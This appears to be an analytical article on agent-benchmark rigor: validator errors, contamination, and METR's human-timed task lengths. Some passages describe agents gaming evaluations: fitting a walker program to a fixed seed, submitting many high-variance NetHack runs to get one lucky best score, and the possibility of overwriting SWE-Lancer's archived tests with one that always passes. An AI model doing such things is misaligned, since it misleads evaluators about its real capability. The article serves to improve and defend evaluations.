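Agents can overfit a secret seed without learning what it is. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, describes several cases from building a set of 134 long tasks. In one task, agents had to write a program to control a simulated two-legged walker. The validator scored every submission on the same run, with a fixed seed. Agents could see each program's score and adjust the program before resubmitting, so they fitted their programs to that run. One program scored 301.5 on it but averaged about 12 over 100 other runs.

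Drawing a new seed for every submission lets an agent raise its score through luck if only the best score counts. In a task based on the dungeon game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed seed from its program after working out that more random variation would improve its chances of one very high score. It made 311 submissions, with an average score of 484 and a best score of 1,501.

Averaging each submission's score over many seeds reduces both problems. Suppose a program's scores are normally distributed across seeds, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. If the validator scores 100 submissions of this program on one new seed each, the best score will be about 100. If it averages each submission over 25 new seeds, the standard deviation falls to 20/√25 = 4, and the best score will be about 60.

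The *EdgeBench* team revised or dropped the affected tasks before releasing any official results. The team now scores tasks that involve chance on sets of hidden seeds and limits how often agents can submit. An agent could still fit its program to a fixed set of seeds, but its walker would have to cope with every run in the set, which is much closer to what the task was meant to measure.

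## Deterministic validators and their errors

A new private seed stops developers from preparing for particular instances, but the score still depends on the validator. Most validators for agents are deterministic, meaning the same result always gets the same verdict. This makes scores easy to produce and reproduce, but they can still be wrong, because a flawed validator repeats the same mistake every time.

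### Tests, final states and recalculation

The validator for the `kernS` repair calls the repaired function on a fixed input and compares the output with a fixed answer. Some evaluators instead use fuzz testing, in which a program generates random inputs and compares the output of the agent's code with that of a reference version. The inputs need to include cases where incorrect code would give a wrong output. The function relu(x), common in neural networks, returns 0 for every negative number, so a test that used only negative numbers would also pass a program that always returned 0.

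Other validators compare the final state of the environment with a goal state, regardless of how the agent got there. τ-bench (also written TAU-bench), a customer-service benchmark, scores most of its tasks this way. If a customer wants to move from a morning flight to an evening one, the goal state is a database in which her reservation shows the evening flight and nothing else is different. As *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains, the goal state comes from a correct sequence of tool calls that someone wrote in advance, but the agent can reach it by another route. The comparison should also cover things the agent should not change. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a set of 224 office tasks such as scheduling and file management, compares the whole environment before and after, so an agent that moves the right meeting but deletes another one fails.

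Engineering tasks often have many acceptable answers, so there may be no single goal state. Trashchenkov's validators for electric power tasks recalculate the result and check it against constraints. Suppose a small grid needs 100 kilowatts for an hour, its generator can supply at most 80, and its battery holds 30 kilowatt-hours. Taking 80 kilowatts from the generator and 20 from the battery satisfies every constraint, as does 75 and 25. Taking all 100 from the generator exceeds its limit and scores 0. Among the acceptable schedules, the cheapest scores 1 and the others lose marks in proportion to their extra cost. The benchmark records the agent's explanation but does not score it.

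All of these methods can give the same wrong result every time. One SWE-bench task is to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that it reads type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. An agent that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails with an import error, and rerunning the tests doesn't help because the failure isn't random.

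### Outcome validity and task validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two conditions that a score has to meet:

- **Outcome validity:** the validator accepts a result if and only if the agent succeeded at the task.
- **Task validity:** the agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the capability that the task is meant to measure.

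The Pylint tests lack outcome validity because they reject successful repairs. A task lacks task validity if its answer is left in the working folder, because an agent can succeed by copying it.

The researchers turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how benchmark builders report their results. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The researchers also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on web applications. These are some of the faults they found:

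| Benchmark | Fault | Estimated effect on scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | The agent can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without solving anything |
| CVE-Bench | For one type of attack, the validator looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
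| OSWorld (computer use), browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |
| WebArena (web tasks) | Loose text matching and a model judge that nobody had validated | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

These effects aren't comparable. The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining code that agents had already written. The SWE-Lancer figure is what an agent could get by sabotaging the tests. The OSWorld figure looks like an upper limit, because website changes broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%), and the loss could be that large only if the agent would otherwise have solved all 13.

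The CVE-Bench fault shows how a validator can check for a sign of success instead of success itself. In one kind of database attack, the attacker sends a query that makes the database pause if a guess is correct, then measures the delay. The validator searched the database's log for the pause command, `SLEEP`. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, even if the database never paused.

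### The agent that did nothing

τ-bench includes requests that the agent ought to refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The goal state for such a task is an unchanged database, and an agent that sends only empty replies leaves the database unchanged too. Zhu and colleagues found that these tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the refusal tasks as well, presumably by making changes that the airline's policy forbids.

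The paper classifies this fault under task validity in one place and outcome validity in another, and both are defensible. If success means leaving the database unchanged, the verdict is correct but the task is badly designed, because an agent can pass without knowing the ticket rules. If success means working out that the rules forbid the change and telling the customer, the task is fine but the validator wrongly passes an agent that says nothing.

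The 38% is the score of an agent with no ability, not the amount by which τ-bench inflates a real agent's score. A good agent that reads the policy and declines the request deserves the same credit. The do-nothing score is also lower across the whole benchmark. The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *Τ bench* lists 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, so doing nothing would pass about 26 of 165, or 16%.

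A second, less common fault affects 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks. In these tasks, the validator searches the agent's reply for a piece of text from the database, so an agent can pass by pasting the entire database into its reply.

Several groups have since corrected τ-bench. *SABER* (2025) describes a new audit of both sets, which found contradictory booking policies and instructions to pay with "the credit card" for customers who had several. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known faults on its *Benchmark* page, and now offers a version with only the other 26. Sierra, which maintains τ-bench, released a new edition in March 2026. In its announcement, *τ³-Bench*, the company reports that it corrected wrong expected actions in the airline, retail and telecom tasks and tightened the evaluation criteria.

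Sierra's announcement doesn't mention the do-nothing problem, so it is unclear whether these repairs fixed it. τ-bench can also check which actions the agent took and what it told the customer, and an agent that said nothing would fail if the second check counted. But according to *A Matter of TASTE*, published in May 2026, the main score excludes both checks on most tasks. Running an empty agent on the corrected tasks would easily settle the question.

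### Two audits of coding benchmarks

Faults in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's cleaned-up selection of 500 tasks, mostly lowered scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks. OpenAI chose the ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they raised. They concluded that 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible:

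- 49 tasks had tests that insist on details the description doesn't give, as in the Pylint case.
- 26 tasks had tests that check for features the description never asks for. One SymPy task describes a single fault in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- 7 tasks had other faults.

The 59% figure applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble with, which are the most likely to have bad tests. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and this is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Those probably contain few tests that reject good patches, because o3 passed them consistently, but they could contain tests that accept bad ones. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that incorrect patches passed the tests for 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

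If all 82 tasks were impossible, no agent could legitimately score above 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for improvement. But some models passed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly mention. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django, the software that the task involves.

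OpenAI then looked for contamination in other models. For every task, it had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, trying different ways to elicit memorized details. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so after seeing only the task's ID. GPT-5 had been given the fixes and might have revealed them, so a second model checked the worst cases for such leaks. The experiment shows that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

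Contamination and faulty tests also make each other worse. A test that requires a name the task never mentions rejects most otherwise correct repairs but accepts one from a model that has memorized the official fix, so it partly measures memorization.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automated filter read the instructions, tests and past attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated only the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Unlike the 59.4% figure, this is a share of the whole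 public set, but it may be too low because OpenAI counted all 445 unflagged tasks as sound.

If the 30% of these 731 tasks that OpenAI considers broken were impossible, the highest honest score would be 70%. The leading model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of them. It may have passed some because their tests were too weak to reject incomplete repairs, a fault that the engineers saw in 9.4% of the benchmark and the AI investigators in 4.1%. A model may also guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code or have memorized the original fix, although OpenAI found less contamination here than in SWE-bench Verified. Or the reviewers may have been too strict. Subtracting 30% from the possible score, or adding it to an agent's score, would therefore not correct the results.

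### Correcting a score for validator errors

With the validator's error rates, an evaluator can work out how far a score is off. Let p be the share of attempts that truly succeed. Let f_n be the false-rejection rate, the share of true successes that the validator rejects, and f_p the false-acceptance rate, the share of true failures that it accepts. The validator accepts p(1 − f_n) of all attempts correctly and (1 − p)f_p wrongly, so

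observed pass rate = p(1 − f_n) + (1 − p)f_p

If the true success rate is p = 0.40 and the validator has a false-negative rate of f_n = 0.10 and a false-positive rate of f_p = 0.20, then in 100 attempts it accepts 36 of the 40 true successes and 12 of the 60 failures. The observed success rate is 48%, which is 8 points too high, even though the validator judges 84 of the 100 attempts correctly.

Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

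p = (observed pass rate − f_p) / (1 − f_n − f_p)

Here that is (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.40.

With these error rates, the same validator would overstate the success rates of weak agents and understate those of strong ones. An agent that always fails would score 20%, and one that always succeeds would score only 90%. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true success rate of 67%. The validator would also shrink a true gap of 10 points between two agents to 7, because each point of true success rate adds only 1 − f_n − f_p points to the observed rate.

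The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. An evaluator who assumes that f_p is 0.20 would correct an observed rate of 48% to 40%, but the true rate is 47.5% if f_p is actually 0.10 and 30% if it is 0.30. Dividing by 0.70 also magnifies sampling error. With 500 independent tasks, the standard error rises from about 2.2 percentage points for the observed rate to 3.2 for the corrected one.

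As f_n + f_p approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the correction becomes useless. At 1, the validator accepts successes and failures at the same rate, so its results carry no information. A corrected rate below 0 or above 1 indicates that the error rates are wrong or the sample is too small.

Agents can have different error rates on the same benchmark. A model that remembers the names the tests expect has a lower f_n than one that doesn't, and an agent that exploits weak tests has a higher f_p. Suppose two agents both truly succeed 40% of the time and both have an f_n of 0.10. If one has an f_p of 0.20 and the other 0.50, their scores will be 48% and 66%. Correcting both scores with the first agent's error rates would widen this false gap from 18 points to about 26, because the correction divides it by 1 − f_n − f_p, which is 0.70.

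Evaluators usually estimate errors by having experts recheck some results, but the error rates among accepted and rejected results are not f_p and f_n. In the example, 12 of the 48 accepted results are wrong (25%), and 4 of the 52 rejected results are right (about 8%). Using these figures as f_p and f_n in the correction gives a success rate of 34%, when the true rate is 40%. If the experts recheck random samples from both groups, evaluators can estimate the true rate more simply by multiplying each group's share of all results by the proportion of that group that is right, then adding the two products. Here that gives 0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.08, or about 0.40.

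When a validator's errors come from a few identifiable tasks, it is better to repair or remove those tasks than to adjust the total score. In τ-bench, for example, an agent that does nothing passes every refusal task and presumably hardly any others. An average false-acceptance rate of 38% would therefore be too low for the refusal tasks and too high for the rest.

### Testing the validator

Evaluators can find many errors before they score any agent. The simplest precaution is to grade results where the agent cannot interfere. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive inside the agent's environment. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list and overwrite the archive's files without the password, and so replace the real tests with one that always passes. Trashchenkov removes the validator and the answers from each task before giving it to the agent, and argues that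 telling the agent not to look is no protection. He acknowledges that the files are still elsewhere on the same machine, where an agent that searched hard enough could find them, and recommends separate containers for competitions.

An evaluator should also confirm that a known solution passes. The ARC Prize Foundation does a version of this for the games in ARC-AGI-3 by replaying recorded wins and losses and checking that each ends as it should. Repeating this kind of check after release would probably have caught the OSWorld browser tasks that broke as websites changed. But checking a reference solution doesn't test whether the validator accepts other valid solutions. The official Pylint fix passes its tests because it contains `get_annotation`. An evaluator would need a second correct solution, written by someone who hadn't seen the first, to discover that the tests require it.

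Empty and random attempts should fail. *ARC-AGI-3* describes several rounds of random play for each new game. In the first, a program makes up to 50,000 random moves and should not beat any level. The next round extends this to a million moves, and the program must not beat any level after the introductory one. Another million moves test for crashes and corrupted screens. The ARC Prize Foundation also maps the positions a player can reach in a level and estimates the chance that a random player wins, which must be no higher than 1 in 10,000. It publishes the map for only one level, where the chance is 1 in 355. This is an introductory level, which counts least towards the score and where the foundation accepts some lucky wins.

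Random play tests only whether an agent can pass by blind luck, so it would not find a systematic but wrong strategy, such as pasting in a whole database. Trial runs with real agents can reveal more. In CVE-Bench, one goal is to make a web application contact a forbidden server. Agents always passed in trial runs, which made Zhu and colleagues suspicious. They found that the agents could contact the server directly, without attacking the application. Closing this gap lowered success rates by 10%.

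Running the validator several times on the same result shows whether it is deterministic. Some SWE-bench tests fail because of the operating system or Python version rather than the repair. Rerunning the agent, unlike rerunning the validator, needs a strict rule, because retrying genuine failures would inflate the score. Trashchenkov reruns an attempt only if something outside the agent failed, such as a lost connection, and reports scores with and without these reruns.

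Tasks that every agent fails are worth checking, as a validator error in the power benchmark shows. In one task, the agent has to find the damaged section of a power line from indicators that record whether a fault current passed them. If a line runs from a substation past indicators A, B and C, and the damage is between B and C, the current passes A and B but not C, so only A and B register it. In the validator's model of the line, which was off by one position, the indicator just beyond the damage also registered the current. With these readings, the validator would therefore have placed the damage between A and B.

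On one held-out case, all three agents named the same section, which matched both the indicators and the customers' complaints, but the validator marked them all wrong. The benchmark's own checks had missed the validator's error because the reference solver used the same function, so the solver and validator always agreed. Trashchenkov has since tested three of the validators more independently, by comparing them with answers worked out by hand from the underlying formulas. Most of the 41 validators have not had such a test.

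Agreement among agents doesn't prove that the validator is wrong. All three agents also failed the public electric-car task, and Trashchenkov confirmed that they were wrong. As he points out, the method works only while agents are good enough that real failures are rare. On a benchmark where most agents fail most tasks, a unanimous failure is very weak evidence of a validator error, and the evaluator has to recompute the answers independently. The method can also reveal good work that the validator rejects, but not bad work that it accepts. To find bad work, the evaluator has to examine successes too, especially when agents pass hard tasks and fail easy ones.

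### When the check needs a judge

An error-free validator can still leave much of what people want from the work unchecked. Tests can establish that a repair behaves correctly on the inputs they cover, but they usually don't establish that the code is readable, follows the project's conventions or avoids duplicating existing code. A maintainer might reject the repair on any of these grounds. On most τ-bench tasks, an agent that changes the right reservation can pass even if it gives the customer a false explanation. Trashchenkov's tasks use simplified physics and networks of only a few points, so a perfect score doesn't show that an agent could manage a real grid.

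More tests can close some of these gaps. Others require judgement, because nobody can write down in advance what a good answer looks like. OpenAI gives the benchmark GDPval as an example. Domain experts write its tasks in private, and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole. OpenAI concedes that this approach takes a lot of resources.

A language model is a cheaper judge, but it makes errors of its own. WebArena uses one for some tasks. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, Daniel Kang, who worked on the checklist, describes a task that asked how long a route takes. WebArena accepted the agent's answer of "45 + 8 minutes", although the correct answer was 63 minutes. Its judge also accepted empty replies to questions that have no answer, which is another case of the do-nothing problem. Trashchenkov warns that model judges tend to favour answers that are fluent, long or similar to their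 own. Favouring fluency is a risk in engineering because a wrong answer may be very well written.

The checklist therefore requires evidence that a model judge is accurate, agrees with itself and agrees with people. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro compared AI investigators' judgements of the tasks themselves with those of engineers. Where the AI investigators identified a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases, and the engineers found more faults overall. That may be good enough to choose tasks for a person to review, but it would be a poor basis for removing them automatically.

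Trashchenkov thinks a program should check the result wherever it can, and that seems right even for tasks that also need a judge. A program can reject any schedule that overloads a generator or any patch that breaks existing tests, so experts can spend their time on the work that is left.

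## Timing human experts on the same tasks

Evaluators can pay skilled people to do the same hidden tasks as an agent and time how long they take. Without those times, a score of 60% means little to anyone who hasn't seen the tasks, even if the validators are sound, because the tasks could be five-minute fixes or week-long projects.

An expert's successful attempt also shows that the task is possible, that its instructions can be understood, and that its grading accepts work by someone other than the task's author. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark written by professionals such as bankers, consultants and lawyers, experts who had not created or reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch. Their attempts exposed minor problems with the instructions, grading criteria or task data in 10% of tasks, and the benchmark's builders then made the same corrections elsewhere in the set.

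Time is a useful scale of difficulty only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found this to be largely true when they gave 170 software and research tasks to both people and models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) also finds that human time strongly predicts difficulty on METR's software tasks.

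Other measures of effort can be much worse guides to difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found no significant correlation between the price of a freelance programming job and whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. It also found that the length of a video was a poor guide to how hard questions about it were, probably because a question about an hour of video doesn't take many more steps to answer than one about a minute.

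### METR's procedure for HCAST

Most of the longer tasks in Kwa and colleagues' study came from HCAST, METR's collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The study used 97 HCAST tasks, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. In a typical one-hour task, the expert works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writes a program to do it.

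METR hired outside professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It tried to match them with tasks in their own fields. The experts worked in Vivaria, the same software environment as the agents, while METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating. They earned bonuses for completing tasks and for finishing faster than other experts. For tasks that allowed partial scores, METR set a target score that counted as success for both people and agents.

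METR then discarded failed attempts and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. This left 286 successes from about 460 attempts. (The paper also gives a total of 558 attempts, which includes those on RE-Bench, a separate set of research tasks.) A task's length is the geometric mean of its n successful times:

t = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

If one expert finishes in 1 hour and another in 4, the task's length is the geometric mean, √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, rather than the ordinary average of 2.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because people's times on a task tend to differ by ratios, with half the typical time about as common as twice the typical time, and because it predicted the models' results better. METR (2026) calculates that ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher across the suite, as in this example.

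Reviewers also watched 50 of the recordings to see how the experts spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so a ten-minute task might contain only five minutes of actual work. For 66 shorter tasks, such as choosing which file probably contains a password, METR had its own staff use a special web application, because the usual set-up would have added seconds or tens of seconds, more than some of these tasks take.

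### Experts who do not finish

Suppose three more experts try the two-hour task above and each give up after 8 hours. METR's formula excludes their times, so the task still counts as two hours long. An agent that completes it gets credit for a two-hour task, although three of the five experts could not do it in a full working day.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes agents look less capable. The bias should be largest for long tasks, which often fewer than half of the experts completed.

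Kwa and colleagues left the failures out partly because some people lacked the expertise for a particular task and others seem to have been interrupted or bored. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess or give up early, because they could earn more by moving on to a task that suited them better. When the researchers analysed the experts' results the way they analysed the models', the experts' success rate fell to 50% on tasks of only about 1.5 hours. METR was paying them for up to 8 hours per task, so many had probably stopped well before reaching the limit of their ability.

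Statisticians call an unfinished attempt censored. We know that the expert needed more than 8 hours, but not how much more. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include this partial information. A simple version assumes that everyone still working has the same chance of finishing in each hour. The best estimate of the hourly rate is then the number of successes divided by all the hours worked:

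2 / (1 + 4 + 8 + 8 + 8) = 2/29, or about 0.07 per hour

At that rate, half of the experts would finish within ln 2 ÷ (2/29), or about 10 hours. That figure assumes a constant rate, but the median must be over 8 hours regardless, because only two of the five had finished by then.

A cruder correction divides the successful time by the success rate. METR did this in its 2025 comparison of domains for OSWorld, a set of computer-use tasks. People had completed 72.36% of the tasks, so METR divided every task's time by 0.7236, which made it 38% longer. The three methods give very different lengths for the same five attempts:

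| Method | Length of the task |
| --- | --- |
| Geometric mean of successes | 2 hours |
| The same, divided by the 40% success rate | 5 hours |
| Median from survival analysis with a constant rate | 10 hours |

Survival analysis can also overcorrect. It assumes that an expert who stops after 8 hours was as likely to finish soon afterwards as one who kept going, which isn't true of someone who stopped because they didn't know the field. More time also wouldn't have helped someone who submitted a wrong answer after an hour, unless they had noticed the mistake. An evaluator could record why each attempt ended and treat only those that ran out of time as censored. Publishing the success rate next to each time would at least show readers which task lengths depend on a few fast experts.

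### A fixed time instead of a fixed score

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, avoids the problem of unfinished attempts by fixing the time and measuring the score. Its seven environments are open-ended problems in machine learning research. In one, the expert makes a training program run faster without changing what it does. In another, the expert uses small experiments to predict the best design for a much larger model. The experts had 8 hours and were told to get the best score they could.

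Kwa and colleagues set the passing score for agents at the average score of these experts who had worked for 7 to 9 hours, and counted the task as eight hours long. But eight hours is the limit METR chose, not the time people needed to reach that score. Some may have passed it after three hours and spent the rest of the day improving their work, while others never reached it. A two-hour limit would have meant a lower passing score, which would favour agents that make quick progress and then stall.

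Models from 2024 and early 2025 rarely reached the experts' average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 4% of attempts and o1 in 7%, while o3 managed 40%. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was doing so nearly every time. METR's current suite keeps five of the seven environments. Opus 4.5 already had a perfect success rate on one of them, and METR (2026) gives these results for the other four:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
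| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn a small language model into a good chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Build a harness that solves programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best model design from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a damaged language model | 50% | 100% |

All five environments are public, so Opus 4.6 could have trained on them. Anthropic told METR that the model had not, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate because Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other optimisation tasks. Either way, when an agent reaches the experts' average on every attempt, evaluators need the raw scores or a higher pass mark to distinguish it from a better agent.

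### What changes an expert's time

People who know a codebase can be many times faster than equally skilled outsiders. Kwa and colleagues gave outside experts some real issues from METR's own code and compared them with the people who maintain it:

| Issue | Maintainer | Outside expert | Quality of the outsider's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | Ready to merge |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | Needed changes first |
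| 9, second part (slightly altered for the outsider) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | Ready to merge |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | Ready to merge apart from small flaws |

Kwa and colleagues report that maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders. The factor of 5 comes from issue 8, where the outsider had not produced an acceptable repair, so it probably understates the difference.

The agents' results fitted the outsiders' times better than the maintainers'. For issue 11, a maintainer wrote simple comments in ten files in under five minutes, but the agents never fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. For agents using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, this would be surprising on a five-minute task but not on a 93-minute one. The sample is small, but it supports the interpretation in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a "2-hour task" would take two hours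 for a new hire or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project. METR therefore warns that its times are probably too long for professionals doing similar work in their everyday jobs.

That warning is compatible with the bias from ignoring failures. The same measured time can underestimate how long outsiders need, because it leaves out those who failed, and still overestimate how long maintainers need. An evaluator has to decide which group the agent is supposed to match.

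The choice of experts matters within the same group too. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it hired. Motivation can matter as much when comparing success rates directly. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* calculates the figure in its title from where the success curves of Claude Opus 4.5 and METR's experts cross. The post warns against taking the figure seriously and concludes that the comparison needs better human data. If well-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the same calculation would give 35.9 minutes.

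The choice of tools can favour either the experts or the agents. METR generally gives both the same instructions and tools, which makes the comparison fair but may slow down an expert who is used to a different set-up. AI assistance is harder to handle, because if experts can use a strong model, their times partly depend on that model and will change with each new release. METR banned AI tools for HCAST but allowed them for RE-Bench, so the RE-Bench experts may have scored higher than they would have unaided, making the threshold harder for agents to reach.

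### Reporting a human baseline

A statement that "experts took three hours" could describe one maintainer, or the only two of ten contractors who finished. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, lists the details that readers need to interpret such a figure:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the evaluator recruited them
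- how they performed, and how their test differed from the AI's
- the conditions they worked under and the resources they could use

An evaluator who has no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another comparison, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models. These requirements also apply outside chemistry and biology. For timed agent tasks, the evaluator should also publish the number of failures and explain how it handled them in the analysis, because the result in the example above ranges from 2 to 10 hours depending on how failures are treated.

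Developers do not yet report these details consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading models from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard, which covers much more than human baselines. All three developers gave several of the recommended details, but many appeared only in some places, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

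### The shortage of long measured tasks

Agents have improved so quickly that the most informative tasks are now those that take people a day or more, which are also the least likely to have measured human times. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of the 31 had measured human times, and the other 26 had estimates. Six of the earlier 14 had measured times.

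The true number may be lower than five. METR's announcement does not name the five tasks, but the suite contains exactly five RE-Bench environments, all with a nominal length of eight hours. If these are the same five, METR has no task of eight hours or more whose length was measured by timing people until they finished.

Cost is one reason for the shortage. The 2025 study used over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. That much work would cost about $363,000 at $143.61 an hour, the rate Kwa and colleagues use elsewhere for an expert's time. Long tasks are especially expensive because so many attempts fail. If 40% of experts can complete a 20-hour task, an evaluator needs about five attempts to get two successes, which could take 100 hours and cost over $14,000.

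When METR has no time from a successful attempt at a task, a researcher estimates how long the task takes, sometimes with an expert's help. The researcher may base this on a similar task, or on the time someone took while testing the task under looser conditions. When METR checked such estimates on tasks that people later completed, about 80% were within a factor of 4 of the true length, so the estimate for a 10-hour task would usually fall between 2.5 and 40 hours. A single expert's time is not much more accurate, with 80% within a factor of about 3, but the error shrinks as more people do the task. If their errors are independent, four successful times would bring 80% of task lengths within a factor of about 1.6.

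The check covers only tasks that someone completed. Estimates could well be worse for tasks that nobody has finished, which probably include many of the longest ones. METR also expects that it has overestimated the times for most of its longest tasks. If several tasks really take 8 hours and the estimates range from 2 to 32, the tasks with the longest estimates will tend to be the ones overestimated most. Ignoring failed attempts has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

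Other benchmarks have compared estimates with measured times, and their average errors also go both ways:

| Tasks | Average estimate | Average measured time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four "under 15 minutes" repairs from SWE-bench Verified | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
| 96 professional tasks from *APEX-Agents* | 1.70 hours | 1.37 hours |
| Financial tasks from *FrontierFinance* | 12.5 hours | Over 18 hours |

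The SWE-bench Verified estimates were for an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, whereas METR's experts had not worked with it before and took between 8 and 84 minutes. On two longer tasks, the experts took two to three hours, within the estimated one to four hours. Unfamiliarity with the code seems to matter most when the repair is quick.

*APEX-Agents* reports that its time estimates were 33% too high, but that figure compares the measured times for 96 tasks with the average estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours. The estimates for those 96 tasks were 24% too high.

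Analysts took from 6.5 to 35 hours on the tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026), some of the longest measured human times for any agent benchmark. A finance professional had estimated 8 to 16 hours, assuming someone efficient doing familiar work. The analysts needed extra time to follow the benchmark's grading criteria, and some also had to produce slides. Their times didn't always reflect how complex the financial model was. Analysts who had built similar models before were faster, so some of the variation comes from the analysts rather than the tasks.

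Larger collections mostly have shorter tasks or less direct measurements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes two. A 2025 METR study recorded predicted and actual times for 246 issues from experienced developers' own projects, but METR asked for issues that should take no more than two hours. GDPval covers 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, with times that experts reported themselves and reviewers then checked. The paper uses METR's suite for its analysis, partly because its "measured lengths reach furthest into the tail", although METR had estimated 26 of the 31 lengths in that part of the suite.

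Rough times can still put tasks in a sensible order. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) had two annotators give a time range, such as 10 to 30 minutes, for each of its 108 computer-use tasks, then combined the midpoints. GPT-5.5 fully completed 6 of the 25 tasks rated under 45 minutes and none of the 17 rated at 163 minutes or more. Rough times may be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know whether an agent struggles with longer work, but claiming that it can do eight-hour tasks requires knowing which tasks actually take eight hours.

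## Combining pass rates with expert times

If evaluators know how long each task takes an expert, they can convert an agent's pass rate into a task length. METR's 50% time horizon is the expert time of the tasks that an agent completes half the time. Evaluators can calculate this horizon for both public and hidden tests and report the gap between them as a difference in task length.

### From results to a horizon

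The method rests on an assumption about odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each time the expert time doubles, the agent's odds shrink by the same factor, e^−β. Let h be the expert time at which success and failure are equally likely, so the odds there are 1. A task of length t is log₂(t/h) doublings away from h, which gives

P / (1 − P) = exp[−β(log₂t − log₂h)]

Solving for P gives METR's curve:

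P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(log₂h − log₂t)])

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. With a large β, the agent passes nearly everything shorter than h and fails nearly everything longer. With a small β, its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. (The paper by Kwa and colleagues doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, which affects only the size of β.)

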